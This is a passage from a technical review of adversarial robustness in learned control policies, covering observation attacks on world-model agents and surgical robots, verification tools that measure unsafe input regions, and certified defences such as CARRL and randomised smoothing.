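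The main score averages performance over a range of budgets, as a share of a fixed maximum. R2-Dreamer was the most robust variant. On the arm tasks, it scored 0.87 under random noise and averaged 0.56 under the five attacks. On the other tasks, it scored 0.82 and 0.38. The published averages, 0.61 and 0.45, are higher because they include random noise as a sixth attack.

The attack that changed the action probabilities most did the most damage in only 12 of 80 combinations of agent and task. Lowering the agent's value estimates did the most damage in 32, and making its choices more random did the most in 28.

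ARB4WM also varies when the changes occur. The table gives R2-Dreamer's scores on four of the control tasks.

| Frames altered | Random noise | Average of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| First half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Every second frame | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.96 | 0.95 |

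Three accurate frames out of every four were enough to prevent most of the damage. Attacks on the first half of an episode did more damage than attacks on the second half, although both altered the same number of frames. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors that linger in the agent's memory. That is plausible, but an agent without memory might show the same pattern, because a robot that falls early has more of the episode left in which to lose reward.

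These timing tests also allowed fairly large changes to the image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the largest change was 0.12, or about 31 brightness levels in an 8-bit image. The Atari attacks described earlier often needed a change of less than one level.

### Learned policies in telesurgery

Physical tests are rarer. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 620 trials on a surgical research robot, ten per condition. The robot either moved a piece of foam, representing dead tissue, into a container or pushed a needle through artificial tissue. Its three policies learned by imitating a human operator, not by reinforcement learning. The tester knew the policies' weights and could alter the video but not the robot's commands.

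Random noise reduced success by at most one trial in ten for any policy on either task. Across all the attacks in the main comparison, average success fell from 72% to 11%. When the attacks aimed only to disrupt the policy and adapted to each frame, the robot failed in all 120 trials. Ten trials give only a rough estimate for any single condition, but failure in all 120 is hard to attribute to chance.

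Some failures were abrupt, with the gripper suddenly overshooting, while others built up gradually. A diffusion policy, for example, kept moving smoothly while its errors accumulated, until it missed the foam or held the needle at a poor angle. The researchers also tried to steer one joint in a chosen direction. Their most effective method shifted that joint's action by less than 5% per step on average, yet the robot completed only one of 30 foam trials. They explain that the small shifts added up over time, and the recorded movements support this. However, the percentage covers only one joint. Another method hardly moved that joint in the chosen direction and still caused nearly as many failures, so changes in the other joints must have mattered too.

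In an informal test, nine students from the laboratory watched recordings of the foam task and pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. With a fixed pattern added to every frame, they took 6.3 seconds on average, and the gripper deviated from its normal path by an average of 11.7 mm. With changes that resembled a shift in lighting, the averages were 5.2 seconds and 43.4 mm. The students noticed a third attack after 1.8 seconds, partly because computing it visibly slowed the video. These times are a rough guide at best. The students knew they were looking for faults, which may have made them quicker than a surgeon with other things to watch, but they may also have been less familiar with how the robot normally moves.

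### Harm that outlasts the change

Detecting and removing an alteration to an image may not undo the harm already done. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this lasting harm separately from the harm done while the alteration is present. They studied simulated robot arms controlled by OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into actions. This policy, too, learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning.

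The attack added a small patch to the camera images. When the patch was always present, the policy's success rate fell from 91% to 9% on a set of long tasks. In the main experiment, the researchers applied the patch for about two seconds, then removed it and let the same policy continue. They compared this with four other conditions, each starting at the same point in the episode and with the same number of steps left to finish the task.

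| Condition before the policy continued normally | Success, long tasks | Success, goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 36% | 39% |
| Random action errors of equal size, in one fixed direction | 87% | 85% |
| Random action errors of equal size, in changing directions | 90% | 93% |
| Patch with random content | 96% | 93% |
| No change | 100% | 100% |

In the second and third rows, the action changed at each decision by as much as it did under the patch, and in the second row the error also pointed the same way. Yet the policy recovered far more often than it did with the patch. This is strong evidence that the size of an action change is a poor guide to how much lasting harm it does to the task. The experiment covered only one kind of patch, and the researchers could not identify what made its errors so harmful.

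Some of the robots might have finished with more time, since no object left the workspace and every failure came from running out of steps. But longer exposure to the patch made recovery less likely. On the long tasks, the success rate was 78% when the patch was removed just after it began to affect the actions, and 36% when it was removed two seconds later. Two of the three average detection times in the telesurgery test were longer than two seconds, although the robots and tasks were different.

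Policies trained by reinforcement learning may recover better, because training exposes them to the consequences of their own actions. ARB4WM's results can't show whether they do, since its scores for first-half attacks combine the reward lost during the attack with the reward lost afterwards. Wu and colleagues' method would separate the two.

### What average return hides

A policy that earns 1,000 points in 99 episodes and crashes for zero points in the hundredth has the same average return, 990, as one that earns 990 every time. Reporting the spread, the worst episodes and the number of crashes would distinguish them. In Qiaoben and colleagues' Hopper test, random noise lowered the average return by only 13% but doubled the standard deviation from 397 to 798. Small samples can also miss rare failures. After 20 runs without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate is still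 14%.

Some harms don't appear in the reward. ARB4WM reports returns and success rates, so a robot arm that knocks something over and then presses the right button counts as a success. Wu and colleagues also recorded physical contact on the long tasks. The arm touched its surroundings for an average of 8.9 steps after the adversarial patch and 0.5 without it. Not all contact is harmful, but success rates don't reflect this difference.

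An input change can raise the return while making the policy less safe. If a delivery robot's reward depends only on speed, a false distance reading that makes it pass closer to people may earn it more reward. An adversary trained to lower the return would avoid that change. To find it, testers have to measure safety separately, for example by counting near misses, and search for the input changes that increase that count most.

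## Measuring how much of the input space is unsafe

Running a policy tests only the inputs that come up during the run, even when an attacker chooses some of them. A verifier can check a whole region of inputs, though usually for only one decision at a time. Researchers have used verifiers to measure how much of a region leads to unsafe actions and map where those actions occur.

### Proof or counterexample

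Single-step verification asks whether any input in a stated region makes the policy choose a forbidden action. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define the question by a policy $f$, a region of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of forbidden outputs $\mathcal{Y}$. The policy violates the property if

$$\exists\, x \in \mathcal{X} \ \text{ such that } \ f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

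In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. The region $\mathcal{X}$ contains every set of readings that differs from the readings for that scene by no more than the sensor's error, and $\mathcal{Y}$ contains every output in which "forward" scores highest. The verifier either finds a counterexample, which is a set of readings in $\mathcal{X}$ that would send the robot forward, or proves that none exists.

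This test covers only the choice of action. A policy can pass it and still alternate between turning left and right forever, so checking whole trajectories is a separate and harder problem.

Some verifiers translate the network and the property into logical constraints and search for an input that satisfies them. Others calculate bounds on the outputs over the whole region. If the bounds exclude every forbidden output, the property is proved for that region. If they are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the region and calculates bounds for each part. In the survey's tests on trained policies, tools based on bounds outperformed exact solvers as the number of questions grew.

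For networks with ReLU units, deciding whether any input violates a safety property is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also give fast solutions to many other problems for which researchers have found none in decades of work.

### From a yes or no to a share

A single counterexample doesn't show whether unsafe inputs are common or extremely rare. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses 45 neural networks, and 34 of them break the same rule about encounters with a distant, much slower aircraft. A verifier that only checks whether a network breaks the rule can't rank those 34 by the share of their inputs that are unsafe.

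Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, therefore proposed counting the unsafe inputs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the count is finite, but it is simpler to think of it as a volume. The Violation Rate is the unsafe share of the region:

$$\text{Violation Rate} = \frac{\text{volume of } \{x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}\}}{\text{volume of } \mathcal{X}}$$

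They proved that exact counting is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check. Counting counterexamples is at least as hard as checking whether one exists, because a count above zero means one does, and most researchers expect counting to be much harder.

Corsi and colleagues adapted the Violation Rate to reinforcement learning as the Adversarial Rate, which is still the share of inputs that are unsafe. They added a separate rate for each subregion, such as a grid cell, to show where the policy acts unsafely. They also keep a list of the unsafe inputs, start the policy near them in simulation and count the collisions.

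### Splitting the region with ProVe

Corsi and colleagues calculate the rate with ProVe, a tool that works as follows:

1. Give each input a range of values instead of a single value, and work out the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, layer by layer.
2. If the resulting output range is entirely allowed, mark the region safe. If it is entirely forbidden, mark the region unsafe.
3. If the range contains both, split the region in half and repeat the process on each half.
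4. Stop when the undecided pieces reach a minimum size, and add up the volumes.

A network with one input and two ReLU units shows how this works:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.2)$$

Let $x$ run from 0 to 1, and let the output be unsafe when $y$ is above 0. The first unit lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.8, so the method calculates a range of −0.8 to 1 for $y$. Because this range includes both safe and unsafe values, the method cannot classify the whole interval as safe or unsafe. The true range of $y$ is only −0.3 to 0.2. The calculated range is wider because it combines the highest value of one unit with the lowest value of the other, although these occur at different values of $x$.

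On the left half, from 0 to 0.5, the first unit is always 0 and the second is between 0 and 0.3, so the output $y$ is never above 0 and ProVe marks this half safe. ProVe has to split the right half further. On the piece from 0.9375 to 1, for example, the first unit is at least 0.875 and the second is at most 0.8, so $y$ is at least 0.075 and ProVe marks the piece unsafe.

| Rounds of halving | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
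|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 68.75% | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| 6 | 78.1% | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 79.9% | 19.8% | 0.3% |

The exact unsafe rate is 20%, because $y = x - 0.8$ when $x$ is above 0.5. Corsi and colleagues describe ProVe as overestimating the unsafe region. In this example, that would mean counting the undecided pieces as unsafe, which gives a rate of 31.25% after four rounds and 20.1% after ten.

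Splitting soon requires a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Halving each of 17 inputs once produces 131,072 boxes, and halving each twice produces about 17 billion. ProVe doesn't have to split boxes it has already classified, but in the worst case the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Estimating the share

Counting-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues introduced along with the counting problem, estimates the rate by following random paths through the splits:

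1. Try to count the unsafe inputs exactly, and give up after a fraction of a second.
2. If the count didn't finish, sample some unsafe inputs and split the region so that about half of them fall on each side.
3. Choose one side at random, discard the other, and return to step 1.
4. Once a count succeeds after $s$ splits, multiply the unsafe volume in the remaining box by $2^s$ and divide by the volume of the original region. Shrink the result slightly, by a factor of $2^{-\beta}$.
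5. Repeat the whole process $t$ times and keep the lowest estimate.

The lowest estimate is very likely below the true rate, even if the splits are badly unbalanced. Each unsafe input remains after $s$ random choices with probability $2^{-s}$, so multiplying by $2^s$ gives the true rate on average. After the shrinking step, the average estimate is $2^{-\beta}$ times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a single estimate is too high with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$, and all $t$ estimates are too high with probability at most $2^{-\beta t}$. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, the latter probability is below 1%. Running the same method on the safe inputs gives an upper limit on the unsafe rate.

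For one small network with two inputs, exact counting took 234 minutes and found that 20.78% of the input space was unsafe. Counting-ProVe took 42 minutes and gave a range of 19.7% to 22.6%. For a network with five inputs, exact counting did not finish in 24 hours, while Counting-ProVe took about two hours.

If only the overall rate of unsafe inputs matters, plain random sampling is usually a better choice than Counting-ProVe. About 26,500 random inputs can estimate any rate to within one percentage point at 99% confidence, however many inputs the network has. On one ACAS Xu network, Counting-ProVe took 246 minutes to place the rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) later reported a rate of 0.75% for the same network and rule, using a million random inputs. This took 0.6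 seconds on a different computer.

Sampling can't prove that a rate is zero, however. If one input in ten million is unsafe, a million random draws will contain no unsafe inputs about 90% of the time. Counting-ProVe also works poorly for rates below about 1%, so Corsi and colleagues checked those cases with ProVe or another complete verifier.

### Finding the regions themselves

Several methods return a set of boxes or other simple shapes that cover most of the safe or unsafe inputs, because engineers can't tell from an overall rate which inputs to avoid.

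ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the million-input test, splits the region as ProVe does but replaces the interval calculation with sampling. If 3,500 random inputs from a box are all safe, it marks the box safe. If they are all unsafe, it marks the box unsafe, and if they are mixed, it splits the box. With 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of each box that it marks safe is actually unsafe. For one navigation policy with 22 inputs, it found 545 safe boxes covering 64.7% of the region in about a minute. Random sampling put the true safe share at 67.6%, so the boxes missed little.

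The 0.5% allowance matters when unsafe inputs are rare. If 0.05% of a box is unsafe, 3,500 random draws miss the unsafe part about 17% of the time, and ε-ProVe then marks the whole box safe. The guarantee still holds because 0.05% is within the allowance.

ε-ProVe can also return thousands of tiny boxes, which are hard to interpret. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, addressed this with RF-ProVe. It labels 20,000 random inputs and trains many shallow decision trees on them, each of which divides the region into boxes. It keeps the boxes that appear to contain only the wanted inputs, then draws new samples from them and discards any box that fails. This second check is important. Without it, about 3.5% of the returned volume was wrong on a lunar lander task, compared with 0.3% when the researchers included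 it.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives proofs rather than statistical guarantees. It bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the input. Where the lower bound is above a threshold, the output must be too, so PREMAP can include that part of the region without sampling it. It can rule out any part where the upper bound is below the threshold. It then splits the piece with the largest remaining uncertainty, either along an input or at the point where a ReLU unit switches on.

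Linear bounds solve the earlier example much faster than intervals do. After one split at 0.5, both units are active on the right half, and the bounds become exactly $y = x - 0.8$. This shows that the unsafe region is everything above 0.8, without further splitting. Interval propagation needed ten rounds to get close because it doesn't account for both units depending on the same $x$.

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues reproduces a comparison table from the RF-ProVe paper. Each entry gives the share of the target region the method found, the share of its answer that was wrong, and the time it took. The aircraft system is related to ACAS Xu but smaller, and Dubins rejoin is an aerospace control task.

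| Task and target coverage | Exact method | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 90% | 100%, 0%, 6,352 s | 90.8%, 0%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.02%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.06%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole, 75% | – | 75.5%, 0%, 32 s | 76.5%, 0.27%, 2 s | 76.8%, 0.3%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander, 75% | – | 75.1%, 0%, 85 s | 76.5%, 0.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 0.3%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin, 90% | – | 78.7%, 0%, 656 s | 85.0%, 0.3%, 260 s | 90.1%, 0.3%, 66 s |

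The coverage figures are similar because the researchers set a target for each task, and most methods stopped soon after reaching it. On Dubins rejoin, however, only RF-ProVe reached 90%. It used 136 boxes, while PREMAP used 1,002 pieces and ε-ProVe used 4,929. On CartPole and the lunar lander, ε-ProVe was the fastest.

The original experiments mapped the inputs that lead to a chosen action, such as pushing the cart left, although the survey describes these figures as coverage of the unsafe inputs. The figures are good evidence of how quickly the methods can map a region, but they don't measure how much of any policy's input space is unsafe.

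The speed comparison may also be out of date. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, made PREMAP at least ten times faster on reinforcement learning tasks, which could remove much of RF-ProVe's advantage. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses such a map while training a network to learn which states are safe, so that training needs fewer rounds of verification.

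### Unsafe inputs in policies that passed their tests

Corsi and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of unsafe inputs in trained policies. In the grid task described earlier, which they call Jumping World, all 25 policies had unsafe inputs despite passing long tests without a collision. The policies were five snapshots from each of five training runs with different random seeds.

They then studied a harder task, TurtleBot navigation with 15 lidar readings. They trained these policies with PPO and repeated the experiment with TD3. The table gives the range across seeds for each group. Its last column comes from runs that started near the unsafe inputs ProVe had found.

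| Task and training | Successful runs | Collisions in ordinary tests | Adversarial Rate | Collisions near unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping World, PPO | 91–95% | 0% | 0.05–0.09% | 1.1–2.1% |
| Navigation, PPO | 94–98% | 1–2% | 0.8–2.8% | 17–23% |
| Navigation, TD3 | 95–98% | 1–2% | 1.0–6.5% | 12–34% |

The navigation result is more worrying. The PPO policies collided in only 1–2% of ordinary test runs, but in about 20% of runs that started near inputs on which they were known to act unsafely. The TD3 results show that the problem isn't specific to PPO.

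Unsafe inputs usually involve a nearby obstacle, which could make any policy crash more often. To test whether this explained the rise in collisions, Corsi and colleagues took the unsafe inputs of the first navigation policy and started the other four policies near them. Those four collided in only 1–3% of runs, compared with 17–21% near their own unsafe inputs. This largely rules out the obstacle alone as the cause and points to the combination of policy and input.

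The researchers said they kept only Jumping World policies with a success rate of at least 95%, but four of the five listed averages are between 91% and 94%. The unsuccessful runs ended in endless loops, not collisions. For navigation, they gave the cut-off as 95% in one place and 94% in another, and two of the PPO policies are at 94%. Incomplete training might therefore explain some of the unsafe inputs, but it can't easily explain all of them, because the navigation policy with a 98% success rate had an Adversarial Rate of 2.1%, above the average for its group.

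Corsi and colleagues conclude that verification finds unsafe inputs that even extensive random testing misses. This is true of their tests, which ran episodes, but would probably not be true of inputs drawn at random from the region that the verifier searched. If 0.05% of that region is unsafe, 10,000 random inputs would include five unsafe ones on average, and the chance of drawing none would be below 1%. Random sampling would be a first check that needs little computation, with verification reserved for policies that pass it.

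### Where the unsafe inputs lie

Jumping World is well suited to mapping because two of the policy's inputs give the robot's position. Each cell of the map can show how often the policy acts unsafely when those two inputs fall within it. The obstacles appear at random, so every cell should be about equally difficult.

Corsi and colleagues mapped the unsafe inputs for the best policy from each of five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. All five policies had performed almost identically in tests, but they differed in how many inputs were unsafe and where those inputs were located.

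The unsafe regions also moved during training. In one run, mapped at updates 440, 460, 480 and 500, the worst cell was at first near the bottom left corner. By update 500, the rate in that cell had fallen by more than half, while the rate in a cell near the top right had risen about thirtyfold. The researchers conclude that even slightly different versions of a policy may have completely different unsafe regions. Their maps suggest a more gradual change, since each looks fairly similar to the one before. But the first and last maps, 60 updates apart, differ enough that engineers would need to verify a policy again after any further training.

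These results are compatible with Korkmaz's finding that policies share sensitive directions, so that a pattern that fools one Atari policy often fools another. Two policies can be sensitive to the same change in input but act unsafely on different inputs. Suppose driving forward is unsafe when an obstacle is less than 30 cm away. One policy drives forward whenever the front reading is above 15 cm, and another whenever it is above 25 cm. At a reading of 20 cm, only the first policy acts unsafely, but an error that raises the front reading pushes both towards driving forward.

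The two studies also disagree about the cause. Corsi and colleagues take the differences between maps as a sign that unsafe inputs come from the individual network, while Korkmaz attributes the shared directions to the environment. Both could be partly right. The environment may influence which directions are sensitive, while the random starting weights influence where the action switches, but neither study tested this. The tasks were also very different, and Corsi and colleagues tried the unsafe inputs of only one policy on the others. Applying Korkmaz's transfer test to the navigation policies would be a good way to find out.

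### Network size and activation functions

Corsi and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes. For each size, the table gives the average Adversarial Rate of the four best policies and the spread between them.

| Hidden layers × units per layer | Jumping World | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 0.09% ± 0.04 | 1.69% ± 1.35 |
| 4 × 128 | 0.12% ± 0.01 | 2.14% ± 1.03 |
| 4 × 256 | 0.17% ± 0.03 | 2.52% ± 1.58 |
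| 6 × 256 | 0.20% ± 0.03 | 4.59% ± 0.73 |

They call this a strong correlation and suggest that smaller networks may be preferable when safety is critical. The average rises with each increase in network size in both tasks, but four policies per size is a small sample, and the first three navigation results overlap heavily. Depth and width also changed together in most comparisons, so it isn't clear which one matters.

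The way ProVe calculates the rate may explain part of the trend. Interval bounds tend to get looser as a network gets deeper and wider. If ProVe stops splitting at the same minimum size and counts undecided boxes as unsafe, a larger network would appear less safe even if its true rate were the same. Random sampling doesn't have this problem, so it would be an easy way to check the result.

The choice of activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its inputs, had no consistent effect. Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU, had the lowest rate in Jumping World, at 0.02%, but the highest in navigation, at 2.84%. Networks with sigmoid units never reached the required success rate.

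This comparison also shows roughly how much the averages vary. The ReLU policies in Jumping World had a rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.09% for the smallest ReLU networks in the size comparison. If both groups used the standard two layers of 32 units, as they probably did, the difference comes only from which policies the researchers trained and selected. This difference is larger than the one between the two smallest network sizes.

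### Unsafe volume and actual risk

Marzari and colleagues note that the Violation Rate can be read as the probability of an unsafe action. This is correct if inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the region, but a policy in use receives some inputs far more often than others. For example, 15 lidar beams usually hit a few walls and objects, so neighbouring readings are closely related, and most combinations of 15 independent readings match no real room.

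The difference can go in either direction. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe inputs, and let $\bar{d}$ be the highest density of the inputs that the policy meets, where a uniform distribution has density 1. Then

$$\text{share of steps spent in } U \ \le\ \bar{d} \times \text{unsafe share of the volume}$$

If 0.09% of the input volume is unsafe and no input is more than ten times as common as under uniform sampling, the policy receives unsafe inputs in at most 0.9% of steps. If inputs can be up to 1,000 times as common, the limit rises to 90%, which offers almost no reassurance. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) similarly uses the maximum density to relate the volume that a verifier couldn't certify to how often a safety shield intervenes.

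The navigation results suggest that the Adversarial Rate doesn't reliably rank policies by risk either. Among the five PPO policies, the one with the most collisions near its unsafe inputs (23%) had the second-lowest Adversarial Rate (1.4%). The four TD3 policies, however, ranked in the same order on both measures. Nine policies are too few to be conclusive. Collisions near unsafe inputs also measure how dangerous those inputs are once the policy reaches them, not how often it reaches them.

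Weighting the inputs by how common they are is a partial solution. The improved version of PREMAP by Björklund and colleagues lets users assign a weight to each input, so the rate becomes a probability under a distribution they choose. It needs many more samples if most of the weight falls on a small part of the region.

A related problem affects recurrent policies, which carry memory between steps as a list of numbers called the hidden state. Many combinations of those numbers can never arise in use, so sampling them uniformly would include impossible histories and give misleading results. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to recognise hidden states that the policy can reach, then estimate the unsafe rate among those states only.

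Weighting inputs by how often they occur in ordinary use is less appropriate for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can search for rare inputs. In that case, whether the attacker can reach an unsafe input within the perturbation budget matters more than the total volume of unsafe inputs.

The rate also depends on which safety properties the researchers specify. In Jumping World, every move has a known result and the sensors detect all adjacent obstacles, so the properties cover every possible collision. A rate of zero would mean the policy can't collide. The navigation properties cover only certain dangerous situations taken from earlier studies, so a policy with a rate of zero could still crash in a situation they don't cover.

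The unsafe rate depends on the input region as much as on the safety property. If 2% of a region is unsafe and researchers double the region by adding only safe inputs, the rate falls to 1% even though the policy hasn't changed. The rates of two policies are therefore comparable only if researchers used the same properties and regions for both.

Unlike a Lipschitz constant, the unsafe share of an input region stays the same if an engineer switches from metres to centimetres. But it can change if the sensor records distance on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a region runs from 0.1 to 1 m and the policy acts unsafely only below 0.2 m. The unsafe share is 11% if the input is the distance itself and 30% if the input is its logarithm.

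A high rate doesn't necessarily mean a policy is sensitive to small input changes. The example network has a rate of 20%, but only inputs close to 0.8 are sensitive, because the output is safe below that point and unsafe above it. Another network might have 200 evenly spaced unsafe strips, each 0.001 wide. Its rate would also be 20%, but every safe input would be within 0.002 of an unsafe one, so a tiny input error could cause an unsafe action almost anywhere.

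A policy is easier to make safe if its unsafe inputs form a single connected region than if they are scattered. Corsi and colleagues suggest that a safety shield could take over only inside that region, with little effect on the policy's performance elsewhere. With scattered unsafe inputs, the shield would have to intervene much more widely. Reporting the distance from typical inputs to the nearest unsafe one, alongside the proportion of inputs that are unsafe, would distinguish the two cases.

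The Adversarial Rate comes closest to measuring the effect of small changes when the input region is a small ball around a realistic observation. It then gives the share of allowed errors that lead to an unsafe action. The Jumping World tests are of this kind, since the position error stays within half a cell. Even there, the error may not be the cause of an unsafe action, because the policy might act unsafely at the true position too. Checking the action at the unaltered input first would distinguish these cases.

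## Guarantees for a single decision and for total reward

A certificate is a proven bound on how a policy behaves under any input change within a stated limit. The bound can apply to a single decision or to the total reward of an episode. One way to get a certificate is to calculate bounds on the network's outputs. Another is to add random noise to the policy's inputs and use the known statistics of that noise.

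### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A verifier can warn that an input error might switch an action, but the robot still has to do something. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use bounds on the network's outputs to choose the action. Their method, CARRL, assumes that the true state lies within a known distance of the observation $\tilde{s}$. For each action, it calculates a lower bound $Q_l$ on the network's value estimate over all of those states, and then takes the action with the highest lower bound:

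$$a_{\text{CARRL}} = \arg\max_a Q_l(\tilde{s}, a), \qquad Q_l(\tilde{s}, a) \le \min_{s \in B(\tilde{s})} Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a robot is approaching a pedestrian and its network gives these values:

| Action | Value at the observation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Turn | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

An ordinary policy goes straight because 0.90 is the higher estimate. CARRL turns because turning is worth at least 0.60 wherever the pedestrian really is, while going straight might be worth only 0.20. The bounds also imply that no action is worth more than 0.95 in the true state, so turning gives up at most 0.35.

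The same bounds can sometimes prove that an input change won't switch the ordinary policy's action. The proof succeeds if the preferred action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, which isn't the case here. The action certification rate is the share of steps at which the proof succeeds. CARRL doesn't need this proof, since it can compare the lower bounds at every step.

To calculate the bounds, CARRL first finds the range of each unit's input, much as interval propagation does. If a ReLU unit's input could be either positive or negative, CARRL encloses the unit's output between two parallel lines. This gives a lower bound on each action's value that is a weighted sum of the network's inputs. If input $i$ has weight $A_i$ and may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon_i$, the worst errors lower the sum by $\sum_i \varepsilon_i |A_i|$. Each input can have its own tolerance, so the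 bound can allow for error in a pedestrian's position while treating the robot's own goal as exact.

In Everett and colleagues' collision-avoidance simulation, choosing an action this way took 1.85 ms on average, compared with 0.30 ms for the ordinary network. A slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action more than 99% of the time for tolerances below 0.1.

### Penalising sensitive actions

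Everett and colleagues also propose a rule that penalises an action if its value varies widely within the region:

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[Q_l(\tilde{s},a) - \lambda\,\big(Q_u(\tilde{s},a) - Q_l(\tilde{s},a)\big)\big]$$

Here $Q_u$ is the upper bound and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the robot can also stop, and the value of stopping is between 0.50 and 0.52. With $\lambda = 1$, turning scores $0.60 - 0.15 = 0.45$ and stopping scores $0.50 - 0.02 = 0.48$, so the robot stops. With $\lambda = 0.5$, turning scores higher, so the robot turns.

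A very large $\lambda$ would be dangerous. If an action leads to a crash from every state in the region, its value hardly varies, so the rule could select it over a good action whose value is less certain.

### What the value bounds leave out

CARRL recovered much of the performance lost when observations were altered. In CartPole, where the maximum reward is 200, an attack that could change each of the four inputs by 0.075 lowered the ordinary policy's reward to 105. CARRL with a tolerance of 0.1 restored it to 200. In Pong, the attack moved the ball down the screen by up to seven pixels, a change far too large for a small max-norm bound to cover. CARRL could check every possible ball position exactly, and it performed best when its tolerance roughly matched the size of the attack.

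Larger tolerances made the policies too cautious. In the collision-avoidance task, reward fell sharply once the tolerance exceeded about 0.2. At 2.0, the robot moved away from the other vehicle and never reached its goal.

These tests may overstate CARRL's robustness, because the attack targeted the ordinary rule of choosing the action with the highest value. An attack designed for CARRL might have done more damage.

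The guarantee also covers only the network's value estimates, which Everett and colleagues assume training has made correct. If the network wrongly estimates that driving into a wall is worth 0.9 throughout the region, the bound is valid but useless. Even correct values apply only when later observations are accurate, so they don't limit the harm from an attack that continues.

### Adding noise to get a certified radius

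Randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification, treats the network as a black box. It makes many copies of the observation and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input. The smoothed policy takes the action that the network chooses most often across these copies.

Let $p$ be the probability that the network chooses action A when its input is noisy. If an attacker shifts the observation by a Euclidean distance $r$, the distribution of noisy observations shifts by the same amount. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, for a given $p$, the probability of A falls most if the network chooses A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. In that case, only the noise along the direction of the shift affects whether the network chooses A.

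Before the attack, this boundary is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre of the cloud, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The attack brings the centre closer to the boundary by $r$, so

$$P(\text{A under attack}) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

A remains the most common choice as long as this probability is above one half. The shift must therefore be smaller than the certified radius:

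$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.10$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.10 \times 1.28 = 0.128$. It rises to 0.233 if $p$ is 0.99 and falls to 0.025 if $p$ is 0.6. Raising $\sigma$ increases the radius for a given $p$, but the added noise also tends to make the network less consistent, which lowers $p$.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, adapted the technique to Q-learning by averaging the network's value estimates over noisy copies instead of counting votes. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the network's possible values run from 0 to 1, the radius is

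$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big)$$

This radius is small when the two actions have similar values, as they often do in tasks with frequent decisions. With $\sigma = 0.10$, averages of 0.60 and 0.58 give a radius of 0.0026.

The CROP study's certified ratio is the share of steps whose certified radius is at least a given size. It is the counterpart, for smoothed policies, of the action certification rate. The researchers compared policies from nine training methods. On Freeway, RadialRL, which trains against the worst loss within the perturbation budget, had the largest radii. On Pong, one of Zhang and colleagues' methods did best. The radii in Pong rose and fell periodically as the ball moved back and forth, so an average over the game would hide the most vulnerable moments.

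### What sampling does to the confidence

The probability $p$ is never known exactly, so researchers estimate it from a sample and use a lower confidence limit. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) used 500 noisy copies of each state and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. If 450 copies lead to the same action, the estimate of $p$ is 0.9 but the lower limit is about 0.85, which reduces the certified radius from 0.128 to about 0.10. Even if all 500 do, the limit is 0.986, so the radius can't exceed 0.22.

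If the certificate for each step has a 99.9% confidence level, the chance that every certificate in a 64-step episode is correct could be as low as about 94%. CROP's search over possible episodes may certify many more states. With $N$ states and an error rate of $\alpha$ for each, its overall confidence is $(1-\alpha)^N$, which is 37% for 1,000 states at $\alpha = 0.001$.

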